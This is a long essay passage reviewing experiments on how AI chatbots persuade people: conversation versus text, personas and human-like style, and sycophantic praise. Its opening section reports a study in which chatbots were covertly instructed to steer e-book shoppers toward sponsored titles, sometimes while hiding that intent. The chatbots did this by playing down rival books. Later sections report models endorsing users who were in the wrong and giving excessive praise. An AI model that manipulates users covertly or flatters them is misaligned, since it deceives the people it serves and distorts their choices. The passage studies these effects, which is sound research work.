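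No experiment holds content and intent perfectly constant, but several do so partly. They suggest that turn-taking adds little by itself, although most of them are too small to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

### Choosing a book by search or by chat

A shopping experiment separates format from intent most clearly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

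One group used an ordinary search page, where two of every ten results were sponsored books, placed at the top. Another group told a chatbot what they wanted, and it showed them five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's descriptions unchanged. For three more groups, the researchers also told the chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored books. They randomly assigned each chat user one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results did not differ significantly between models.

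Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
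| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chat raised the share of sponsored choices by 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by another 34.4 points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the increase came mainly from the models' persuasiveness rather than the conversational format.

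The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that a chat without persuasion does little, but it can't show that persuasion would work equally well without a chat, because no group used a search page with equally persuasive text. If such a page had led 57% of people to choose a sponsored book, the chat format would add only about four points. If the figure were 30%, the conversation would account for most of the chatbot's effect. Both figures are hypothetical, and the published results are compatible with either.

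Even the comparison without persuasion is consistent with a moderate effect. Given the margins of error, the true difference could be anywhere from 1.6 points in favour of the search page to 10.4 points in favour of chat. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, so they could easily have missed a five-point difference.

The chatbots' messages give some idea of how a persuasive search page might have performed. Salvi and colleagues looked for 11 persuasive strategies in the conversations and compared how often the models used each one for sponsored books and for other books. The ordinary persuasive chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books in glowing terms, and it tailored its description to the user 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books. It also played down the other books, adding caveats 55 points more often than for sponsored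 books and giving flat descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

The caveats and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of people choosing a sponsored book, followed by tailoring. These are correlations, because the models chose their strategies in response to each conversation. But a search page could describe a rival book flatly as easily as a chatbot could. Tailoring is harder for a page because it depends on what the shopper has revealed. Much of the 61.2% might therefore have occurred without dialogue, though probably not all.

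When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it used these strategies less. The gap in tailoring fell from 65 points to 33, and the gap in flat descriptions from 42 to 8. The chatbot's success rate fell by 20.5 points to 40.7%, still well above what placement alone achieved. The warning and labels hardly changed what the chatbot wrote, and they reduced its success rate by only 5.7 points, which was not significant. This result is discouraging for disclosure rules based on labels.

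Detection scores were low mostly because people suspected nothing. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the ordinary persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its intent. People who did notice usually identified the right books, with 80.1% accuracy for the ordinary persuasive chatbot. So people can miss the influence of AI conversations as well as that of writing suggestions. Ruth would know she was talking to a chatbot, but might not realise it was describing some of her options badly on purpose.

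People did not seem to choose sponsored books just to be polite. Before learning about the sponsorship, they could exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. After the researchers explained the experiment, this share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasive conditions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search page. Most people who had kept a book still wanted it. But most participants in every group had preferred the dollar, so few can have felt strongly about their choice.

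Choosing a book is also different from forming an opinion about schools. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations could change attitudes and behaviour, but that the two effects were uncorrelated. In one of its studies, the approaches that made people feel they had learned more also changed attitudes more (r = 0.85), but did not change behaviour more (r = -0.16). A strategy based on information was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at changing behaviour. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots even used less analytical language for the books they were promoting. Their experiment is good evidence that intent matters more than format when people make a small purchase, but weaker evidence about political opinions.

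### The same facts as an essay, a chat or a game

In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the facts constant instead. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with a supporting fact. For example, recycling aluminium saves up to 95% of the energy needed to make it new. Each participant received the five facts on one topic in an essay, a chat or a text-based game. In one version of the game, the player tried to win support for public transport before a city vote. The software checked off the facts as they came up and kept the chat or game going until all five had appeared.

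The analysis included only 43 people, with 14 in the essay group, 14 in the chat group and 15 in the game group. Afterwards, 79% of the chat group (about 11 people) said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group (about four people) and 14% of the game group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012). However, the formats did not differ significantly in whether people became more convinced that recycling or public transport works, or in whether they intended to recycle or use public transport more. In both the chat and essay groups, 29% said they intended to do more.

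One conversation suggests how an exchange might make an issue feel more important. The chatbot mentioned that commuters can save over $10,000 a year by taking public transport and asked what the participant would do with the money. The participant chose a new laptop and phone. An essay can state the same saving, but it can't make readers decide how they would spend it and write that down. If this is what raised importance, turn-taking worked partly by getting people to persuade themselves, as the behavioural explanation predicts.

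The experiment also shows that feeling informed differs from remembering, because game players rated their own learning lower than essay readers did but remembered more. The average ratings were 4.29 out of 5 for chat users, 4.07 for essay readers and 3.30 for game players. In a quiz on the five facts 24 hours later, chat users averaged 2.93 correct answers, game players 2.60 and essay readers 2.07. The differences in quiz scores were not statistically significant, so the ranking could be due to chance, but the results are a reason for caution about studies that measure learning by asking people how much they learned.

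These results are only suggestive. The facts were the same in both formats, but the chats lasted nearly ten minutes on average, whereas essay readers could finish within three. Participants judged for themselves whether the topic had become more important, and those who enjoyed the conversation might have answered generously. Most participants were also young people who already recycled or used public transport often, which left little room for their intentions to change.

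A much larger experiment with matched arguments found no advantage for chat. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, recruited Americans who were for or against reducing immigration and tried to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale. One group of 287 talked to GPT-4o, which had a set of arguments to use. Another 277 read the same arguments as a list. A third group of 283 talked to a human persuader, who could also see the list and would earn a dollar for changing the participant's mind.

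The chatbot and the list both moved people towards the middle. The list moved them furthest, though none of the differences between the groups was significant. People enjoyed talking to the AI more and felt that it addressed their individual concerns better, but neither predicted opinion change once Walter controlled for trust in the source and self-reported learning. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade by addressing individual concerns. If Ruth changes her mind because the chatbot addresses her worry about eight-year-olds, people who feel that it has addressed their concerns should shift further. However, the finding is a correlation, and self-reported learning is an imperfect measure.

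The list may have had an advantage because it showed people every argument, while a chatbot that stops to answer objections may not get through them all. The samples were also modest, with about 280 people in each group, so a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.24 or larger. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make somewhat smaller differences detectable.

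Walter's other experiment kept the format constant and varied the intent. Each of 811 people discussed American support for Ukraine with one of two chatbots. The one instructed to moderate their views brought them 0.39 points closer to the middle of a seven-point scale than the other did, and some of this effect remained a month later. As with the books, the same format produced different results when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. However, the comparison chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion, so part of the gap may have arisen because it kept people where they were.

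### One message or six turns

Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to find out whether conversation and customisation make political messages more persuasive. In May 2024, GPT-4 tried to change the minds of 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about how far controversial politics belongs in school classrooms. It argued against the view each person started with. Participants answered three policy questions before and after, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of these treatments:

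- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling in which questions help people find their own reasons to change.

Control groups read a message or had a conversation about board games.

The treatments generally shifted opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The researchers had expected the interview to do best and the generic message to do worst, but the interview was often the weakest of the four treatments and had no significant effect on views about immigration. Results were similar when people rated how likely they would be to vote for a candidate who shared the AI's position.

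Of these treatments, the interview is the closest to a conversation without new information, because GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments. It asked about the person's own experience and reflected the answers back. The interview did poorly, which suggests that an attentive exchange is not enough to change opinions. Deep canvassing also did poorly in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, although there the model went on to make arguments.

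To check that the formats differed only in presentation, the researchers had another model summarise, in one sentence, the main argument each participant had seen. Software compared the meanings of these summaries and found that they overlapped strongly across the formats. This is good evidence that the conversations made roughly the same case as the messages, but a one-sentence summary can't show whether one format supported that case with more facts.

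The interactions also lasted only a few seconds to a few minutes, and Argyle and colleagues say that longer conversations might have different effects. They were testing the elaboration likelihood model, which also predicts that people who think hard about an argument will change their minds more durably. A survey that ends straight after the message can't test that prediction.

Conversation did affect one other outcome. After discussing school classrooms with GPT-4, people were more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, while those who read a message were not. The researchers point out that tolerance was one of the AI's arguments on this topic, and the conversations about immigration had no such effect. So the content may explain this result better than the format.

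A smaller study also found little difference in opinion change. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had 50 people discuss five policy questions in Hebrew with a GPT-4 bot on Telegram, and 50 others read a paragraph by a similar bot on each question. People who chatted changed 48 of their 250 yes-or-no answers (19.2%), and people who read changed 46 of 250 (18.4%).

These results don't establish that the two formats are equally effective, because the difference has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The true margin is probably larger, since that figure treats all 250 answers as independent even though each person gave five. The measure also counts every change of answer, including changes away from the bot's position. Results were similar for the group that talked to another person (23.6%) and the group that read another person's paragraphs (21.2%).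 Chatting with the bot made people significantly more confident in their answers, but reading its paragraphs did not.

### What twelve estimates can rule out

In a December 2025 meta-analysis, Hölbling and colleagues found that how well AI did relative to human persuaders did not differ significantly between one-shot messages and interactive conversations (p = 0.525). But they had only eight estimates from one-shot messages and four from conversations (their list of studies shows seven and five), too few for pooling to reveal an effect that each study is too small to detect.

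A p-value of 0.525 does not mean that the formats are equally persuasive. The best estimate was that one-shot messages did worse by 0.048 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.200 worse to 0.101 better. An interval of this width implies a standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the estimate, of about 0.077. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, a true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error:

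2.8 × 0.077 ≈ 0.22

The effect of writing suggestions on opinions about social media was also about d = 0.2, so the meta-analysis could easily miss a difference between formats as large as that entire effect. The three-point advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation is even smaller, about d = 0.12 if the standard deviation is 25.

The studies had 17,422 participants in total, but they differ so much in topic, model and outcome that precision depends more on the number of studies than on the number of people. The conversations and one-shot messages also differed in subject and model. Four of the one-shot estimates were about health, while none of the conversations were, and all the estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from one-shot messages. If AI does especially well with health messages, the difference in subjects could hide an advantage for conversation.

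Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences by analysing format, topic and model together. In that analysis, one-shot messages did worse by 0.494 standard deviations, a large and statistically significant difference. But the analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may be overfitting, or treating chance patterns as real. Because this reasonable adjustment increased the estimate tenfold, neither the original nor the adjusted figure is a good guide to the true effect.

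### Why the largest political study found a lead

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation shifted opinions about three points more than static messages did, which they say contrasts sharply with the results of Argyle and colleagues.

The two studies' results may be more consistent than they seem. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so if conversation adds a fixed three points, they should have detected it. But conversation might add in proportion to a message's effect, and their treatments shifted opinion by only 2.5 to 4 points, while Hackenburg and colleagues' static messages shifted it by more than six. If conversation increases a message's effect by about half, a message that shifts opinion by three points would shift it by 4.5 as a conversation. That difference of 1.5 points is at the limit of what Argyle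 and colleagues could reliably detect.

If low statistical power is the whole explanation, larger experiments should find a small lead for chat on most topics, and smaller ones should tend to favour chat. So far they haven't done so consistently. Walter's results leaned towards the list, and Argyle and colleagues note that a single message was sometimes more persuasive than a conversation. With so few studies, this pattern could be due to chance, but it leaves room for explanations based on what happened in the conversations. Each of these explanations predicts a different result when researchers change one feature of the comparison.

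| If chat's lead comes from | Chat and text contain the same facts | People spend equal time on both | The replies answer somebody else's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information | The lead disappears | The lead remains if the chat still has more facts | The lead remains |
| More time | The lead remains if the chat still takes longer | The lead disappears | The lead remains |
| More relevant replies | The lead remains | The lead remains | The lead disappears |

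Time spent could explain the difference between the two political studies. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations averaged nine minutes, compared with a few minutes at most in Argyle and colleagues' experiments. But nobody randomly assigned people to longer or shorter conversations, and longer conversations usually also contain more facts. Matching a conversation with a text that takes as long to read is also hard, because a nine-minute text would have about 1,800 words and many participants would skim it.

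The evidence that more relevant replies are more persuasive is mixed. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, tailoring was associated with choosing a sponsored book. But for political opinions, Argyle and colleagues' tailored message did no better than the generic one, and personalisation added less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Neither political result is decisive, because neither study isolated the effect of replying to an objection someone has just raised.

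*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of people's value priorities, comes closer to isolating the effect of dialogue. Some participants discussed a dilemma with an AI, while others read a fixed AI response in the same window, with the same "Thinking partner" label but no box for a reply. This keeps the rest of the interface constant, though the fixed response may not contain the same points as the conversations. A stricter control would show people the transcript of another participant's conversation, so that they read just as many facts in the same style, but as answers to someone else's doubts.

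More information is the best-supported explanation for why chatbots shift opinions more. Chatbots had no lead in Walter's experiment, where the chatbot and the list had the same arguments, or in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, where the main arguments were similar. The treatment with no new arguments did worst. The main exception is the rise in perceived importance that Alavi and colleagues found with identical facts, but it rests on 28 people across the chat and essay groups. Information may not explain all of the lead that Hackenburg and colleagues found either, since the rough estimate from the number of claims accounted for little more than half of it. But if information explains most of the lead, a chatbot's main advantage over a writing assistant is that it has room for more evidence. An assistant that showed Ruth a full paragraph of facts about tests, rather than half a sentence,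 should then come close to matching a chatbot, even though it couldn't answer her objections.

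## Whether a persona or a human-like style changes opinions

Giving a chatbot a name and a warm manner should make it more persuasive if the social view is right, but should make little difference if chatbots persuade mainly because they have room to present evidence. Several recent experiments vary the character of an AI system, but many of them measure people's impressions of the system, such as how competent it seems, or their reliance on it, meaning how much of its text or advice they use, rather than their opinions. So far, a persona seems to change impressions easily and reliance sometimes, with little detectable effect on what people believe or decide.

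### A name, a photograph and a friendly tone

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested three human-like cues with 1,256 people who asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The study randomly varied whether each person's chatbot had the name David or a bot code, whether its picture showed a person or a computer, and whether it wrote warmly or like a machine issuing instructions.

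The friendly tone had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, adding 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20 points, a borderline result, and the name added almost nothing. None of the cues significantly changed how much people trusted the adviser's competence or goodwill.

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by raising trust. They compared people by how human-like they found the adviser, regardless of which version they saw, and those who found it more human-like trusted it more. But people who readily see human qualities in a machine may also readily trust machines, so this correlation does not show that human-likeness raises trust.

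Even if it did, the design would have a tiny effect. Each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.22 points more trust in the adviser's competence, and each point of that trust went with 0.32 points less perceived risk. For the friendly tone, this gives:

0.29 × 0.22 × 0.32 ≈ 0.02

That is two hundredths of a point on a seven-point scale. People who said they knew a lot about finance tended to see more risk, not less, in the advice when the adviser seemed more human. Participants rated the risk of following the advice but did not invest anything, so the experiment measured impressions rather than decisions.

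A chatbot with a moderate personality can be more appealing than one with a weak or strong personality. In Rahman and Desai (2026), *Vibe Check*, 150 people planned a trip with a chatbot that expressed its personality weakly, moderately or strongly. They rated the moderate version higher than the weak one on all six measures, including trust, and higher than the strong one on intelligence and likeability. An experiment that compares only very strong and very weak personas could therefore miss a benefit of a moderate one.

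### Eight personalities asking for a donation

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Alex came in eight versions, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The study measured participants' impressions and how much of a virtual €10 they then decided to donate.

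Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities (p = 0.07). People found the pessimistic versions less trustworthy and less competent than the optimistic ones, and were in a worse mood afterward. They still tended to give the pessimistic versions more money, though the difference was borderline (p = 0.05).

Participants' ratings of trust and competence were a poor guide to how much the pessimistic versions would raise. Across all participants, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. The pessimistic versions scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence, so they should have raised about €0.55 less per person. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to feel less gloomy, but they did not test this. That motive could increase donations without changing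 anyone's opinion about wildlife.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because only about 45 people met each personality. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 45 is √(2/45), or about 0.21 standard deviations, so the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is:

2.8 × 0.21 ≈ 0.59

If donations had a standard deviation of €3 (an invented figure), average donations for two personalities would have to differ by nearly €1.80 for the study to reliably detect the difference. Grouping the four pessimistic versions together and the four optimistic ones together puts about 180 people on each side, which lowers the threshold to about d = 0.30. Donations in these two groups differ by roughly d = 0.2, which is below that threshold, so the study can't rule out a persona effect large enough to matter.

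The design also limits what we can conclude about the social view. Every version had a name and a character, so there was no plain chatbot for comparison. The personalities also differed in content, since pessimistic versions were instructed to dwell on loss and death and rational ones to use statistics. If the pessimistic versions did raise more money, the reason may have been their message rather than their manner.

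People also had trouble recognising some of the personalities. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% recognised whether Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% recognised whether it was authoritative or submissive. When Alex was both submissive and optimistic, only about a quarter recognised it as submissive. The study is therefore weak evidence that authority makes no difference to donations.

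### Who people think they are talking to

The best test of a human-like style measured beliefs directly. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief they held that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against that belief over two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Separately, they had the model write either neutrally or like a person.

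Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by about 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people. This fits with *Just the facts*, in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand divided 1,297 people among eight versions of a similar dialogue and found that the effect persisted through most of the changes.

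This result deserves more weight than the donation result because its experiment could detect smaller differences. The table shows the same calculation for each comparison.

| Comparison | People on each side | Smallest difference it could reliably detect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| One of Genç and colleagues' personalities with another | About 45 | 0.59 |
| Their pessimistic versions with their optimistic ones | About 180 | 0.30 |
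| Boissin and colleagues' human-like style with the neutral one | About 480 | 0.18 |
| Reani and colleagues' friendly tone with the machine-like one | About 630 | 0.16 |

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured a model with no effect of label or style by about 518,000 to one. The rival model had six extra terms, covering the label, the style and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. Spread evenly over those terms, the ratio is about nine to one for each, which is good but not overwhelming evidence against a style effect.

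The finding counts against the idea that adding human-like cues makes a chatbot more persuasive. It doesn't count against Nass and his collaborators' view that basic cues are enough, because all the participants had a back-and-forth conversation with the model, which is itself a basic cue. A sympathetic manner might also matter more for Ruth's question about whether tests are fair, which depends partly on values, than for belief in a conspiracy theory, which usually involves getting some facts wrong.

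The evidence on the label is weaker than the evidence on style, because people told they were talking to an "expert" may not have pictured a human. Of those people, 45% later described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The label could also have had opposite effects that cancelled out. An AI may seem more impartial, and backing down in front of one may be less embarrassing, but a human expert may have more authority.

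A later experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found that opinions did shift more when people thought the chatbot was human. It studied 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Two groups debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, which wrote in the same human-like tone to both. One group knew it was an AI, while the other believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group that chatted about the fire service, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points in the group that knew it was an AI and by 13.8 points in the group that thought it was human.

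Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree. In Ballot and colleagues' AI-label group, individual changes in confidence had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the spread in their own study was similar, Boissin and colleagues could have reliably detected a gap of about three points, so they should have detected one of nearly six.

A likelier explanation is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. Excluding them makes sense for studying people who believed the label, but those people may also be more trusting in general. If the 87 doubters had not changed their minds, the average drop for everyone with the human label would have been about 9.3 points, only 1.4 more than with the AI label. If the doubters had changed as much as the AI-label group, the average drop would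 have been about 11.8 points, four more than with the AI label.

Ballot and colleagues offer other explanations. Health matters more to people personally than many conspiracy theories do, and people may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their beliefs more. This fits the idea that people find the same facts more convincing when they trust the source.

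Even if the human label helps, it gives little reason to think that chatbots persuade by seeming human. Ruth knows she is talking to an AI, so she is in the group with the smaller shift. Her chatbot could gain a human partner's advantage only if sounding human were enough, and Boissin and colleagues found no sign that it was.

### Characters inside writing tools

Writing assistants can also be used to test the social view, because designers can give them a persona without adding a conversation. Changing a chatbot's persona tends to change the length, content and tone of its replies, whereas an autocomplete system can be described to users differently while its suggestions stay the same.

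This is roughly what happened in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. The 149 participants, from India and the United States, wrote about subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, including how important it considered family, work and religion. The chart showed GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. It did not affect the AI's suggestions, most of which were unrelated to those values.

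AI text made up 23.8% of the finished essays in the group that saw the chart at the start, compared with 36.4% in the group that never saw it. A system with declared values is more like a person than plain grey text is, but people relied on it less, perhaps because they took the chart as a warning that the AI had a point of view. People whose social values differed more from the AI's also used less of its text, so Ruth might use more text from an assistant that seemed to share her values.

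The reduction is less certain than it looks from the headline figure. The group without the chart answered questions about their own values before writing, while the group with the lower share answered them afterwards, so the chart was not the only difference between them. Another group answered the questions first and then saw the chart. It is a better comparison with the group without the chart, and its reliance was not significantly lower. The analysis also treated each person's two essays as separate observations, which overstates the result's precision.

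In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave a writing assistant a more conventional persona. They had 176 people write an email without AI, a project proposal with a button marked "Ask AI", and a cover letter with a button marked "Ask Emma". Emma was a style and tone coach, but both buttons suggested one sentence at the cursor.

People felt less ownership of their text with either kind of help. On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower with the plain assistant than without AI, and 0.85 points lower with Emma. The small difference may come from the type of document rather than from Emma, because a cover letter is about its writer and probably feels more personal than a project proposal. AI text made up a similar share of both documents, 31% with the plain assistant and 28% with Emma.

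Matching the suggestions to the writer's style had a clearer effect. The researchers randomly chose half of the participants to supply a writing sample, which the model imitated. This raised ownership by 0.43 points and the share of AI text by about five percentage points. If people are persuaded by words they regard as their own, as the behavioural explanation holds, imitating Ruth's style might shift her opinion more than giving the assistant a character would. This would be nearly the opposite of a persona effect, because an assistant that sounds like her is less noticeable as a separate speaker.

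Neither experiment measured opinions, so the social view's prediction that a persona would make a writing assistant more persuasive remains untested. The experiments show that a persona sometimes affects how people use a writing assistant, but use is not a reliable measure of persuasion, because earlier experiments found that people's opinions can shift even when they accept none of the suggestions.

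### Voices and long relationships

Someone who holds the social view could reasonably object that typing with a stranger called Alex for three minutes is nothing like a relationship. People may talk aloud to the same assistant every day for months, and a familiar voice might influence them in ways that a short text experiment would miss. Research so far has only partly resolved this objection.

Spoken conversations can shift opinions. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had UK participants talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The conversations averaged about ten minutes, and people could interrupt the model as they would a person. In two groups, the model had instructions to keep to one side of the question, though not to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views aloud without talking to an AI. The study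 had 616 participants.

Opinions moved towards whichever side the model took, but they moved further when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. They also moved in that direction when the model had no assigned side. The model spoke aloud in all of these conversations, so speech cannot explain why one position was more persuasive than the other. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the model's own leanings, which may have helped it argue one side better.

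The experiment did not include a group that typed, so it cannot show whether speaking with an AI changes opinions more than typing does. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports results for both audio and text, and people in both formats changed their views more than a control group did. But only 24 people used audio, and they could also read a transcript as they talked. With 32 people in the standard text group, the comparison could detect only a difference of about d = 0.75 or larger. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing spoken with written AI persuasion as sparse.

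Research on longer relationships is more extensive, but it mostly concerns feelings about the AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with a version of Llama, Meta's language model, every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it friendlier or colder by a set amount. Friendly versions joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user, while cold ones were formal and distant. Some participants discussed personal matters and others UK policy.

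The friendly versions' appeal faded with use. People rated them 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones after the first session, but only four points more after the twentieth. Users of the friendly versions also showed more attachment. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, by six points on average, and this gap widened over the month. As in the travel experiment, appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, below the strongest setting.

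These findings partly support the objection. A single session overstates how much people will keep enjoying a warm chatbot, and it can't show an attachment that takes weeks to grow. People using friendly versions also scored 2.7 points higher on a measure of reliance that included acting on the AI's advice and using its information. But they did not find the chatbot more helpful, in the first week or the last. If social influence works by making a chatbot's information seem more valuable, a month of friendliness apparently did little to increase that influence.

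The month of conversations did shift people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. Those beliefs might change through direct experience of talking to an AI, without making people any readier to accept a chatbot's view of school tests. Other long studies have also focused on people's relationship with the chatbot. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people's perceptions of a chatbot they talked to once a week for a month, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) examined how three weeks with Replika affected people's social lives.

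Attachment could also increase influence by bringing people back. If Ruth grows fond of Maya and keeps talking to it, she will hear more of its case for tests, even if its friendliness makes none of the arguments more convincing. Kirk and colleagues' design could test this with a modest change. The model would need to favour one side in the policy discussions, and the researchers would need to ask about those policies before the first conversation and after the last.

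## Whether praise and agreement change opinions

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that standardised tests are unfair to young children, and it replies that this is a thoughtful concern. The praise may make her more attached to her view. Or it may make her trust the chatbot more and listen more closely to its case for tests, which would move her towards supporting them. For praise to help explain why chatbots persuade people, the second effect must be stronger than the first.

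Most research concerns sycophancy in general, which mixes praise with agreement. There is fair evidence that people end up surer of themselves after talking to an agreeable chatbot than after talking to a critical one. The evidence that they end up surer than people who use no AI is weaker, and there is hardly any evidence on whether praise helps a chatbot change minds.

### How to tell entrenchment from persuasion

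Suppose a chatbot argues for tests and a supporter's support rises from 70 to 80 out of 100. The chatbot's arguments may have persuaded her, or she may just have liked hearing her own view repeated. An opponent who starts at 30 is more informative, because her support would rise if the chatbot persuaded her and fall if its compliments entrenched her. So a study needs a chatbot that keeps to one side and participants who disagree with it.

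Researchers also have to vary praise separately from agreement. A chatbot can praise while disagreeing ("That's a sharp point, but I still think tests are fair") or agree without praising ("Yes, tests are hard on young children"). If researchers gave everyone the same arguments but randomly chose who also received praise, any difference in how far people moved towards the chatbot's side would come from the praise.

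*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of a user's qualities, efforts or work, so "I understand why you feel that way" is validation but not praise. It also distinguishes praise of the person, of their approach, and of the result. This distinction matters for testing praise separately from agreement, because calling Ruth's objection "a strong argument" partly concedes it, while telling her she has thought carefully does not.

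Their measure counts only praise that the situation doesn't justify:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted

If the answer is negative, it counts as zero. A contribution warrants more praise the further it exceeds what one would expect from that person. If a correct sum scores 1, it is 0.75 above expectation for a child who usually gets a quarter of such sums right, but only 0.05 above for an engineer who gets 95% right (both rates are invented). "Great job" may therefore suit the child but be excessive for the engineer.

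By this measure, 15.1% of responses from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral ones, which suggests that such praise is most common on the kind of question Ruth is asking. What counts as excessive is a matter of judgement, though, and two experienced schoolteachers who labelled responses without special training agreed only moderately with the researchers.

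People seem to perceive flattery and agreement as different things. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations and rate the chatbots. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers had a better impression of chatbots that seemed excited and a worse impression of obsequious ones. But they were judging flattery of somebody else, and might have minded it less if it had been about them.

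Everyday sycophancy is more likely to entrench users' opinions than to change them. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that human flatterers have their own aims and often steer a conversation towards them. AI sycophancy is a by-product of training and mostly appears after the user has expressed a view. For a chatbot to persuade people through praise, someone would usually have to give it a side to argue.

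### Personal quarrels and political opinions

The evidence for concern about personal advice comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In all of these posts, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

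In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma and read a single reply. Endorsement had larger effects there. It raised people's ratings of being in the right by 1.55 and 2.07 points and lowered their willingness to make repairs by 1.04 and 1.34 points.

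The effect also appeared in people's messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those with the disapproving AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the endorsing one. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

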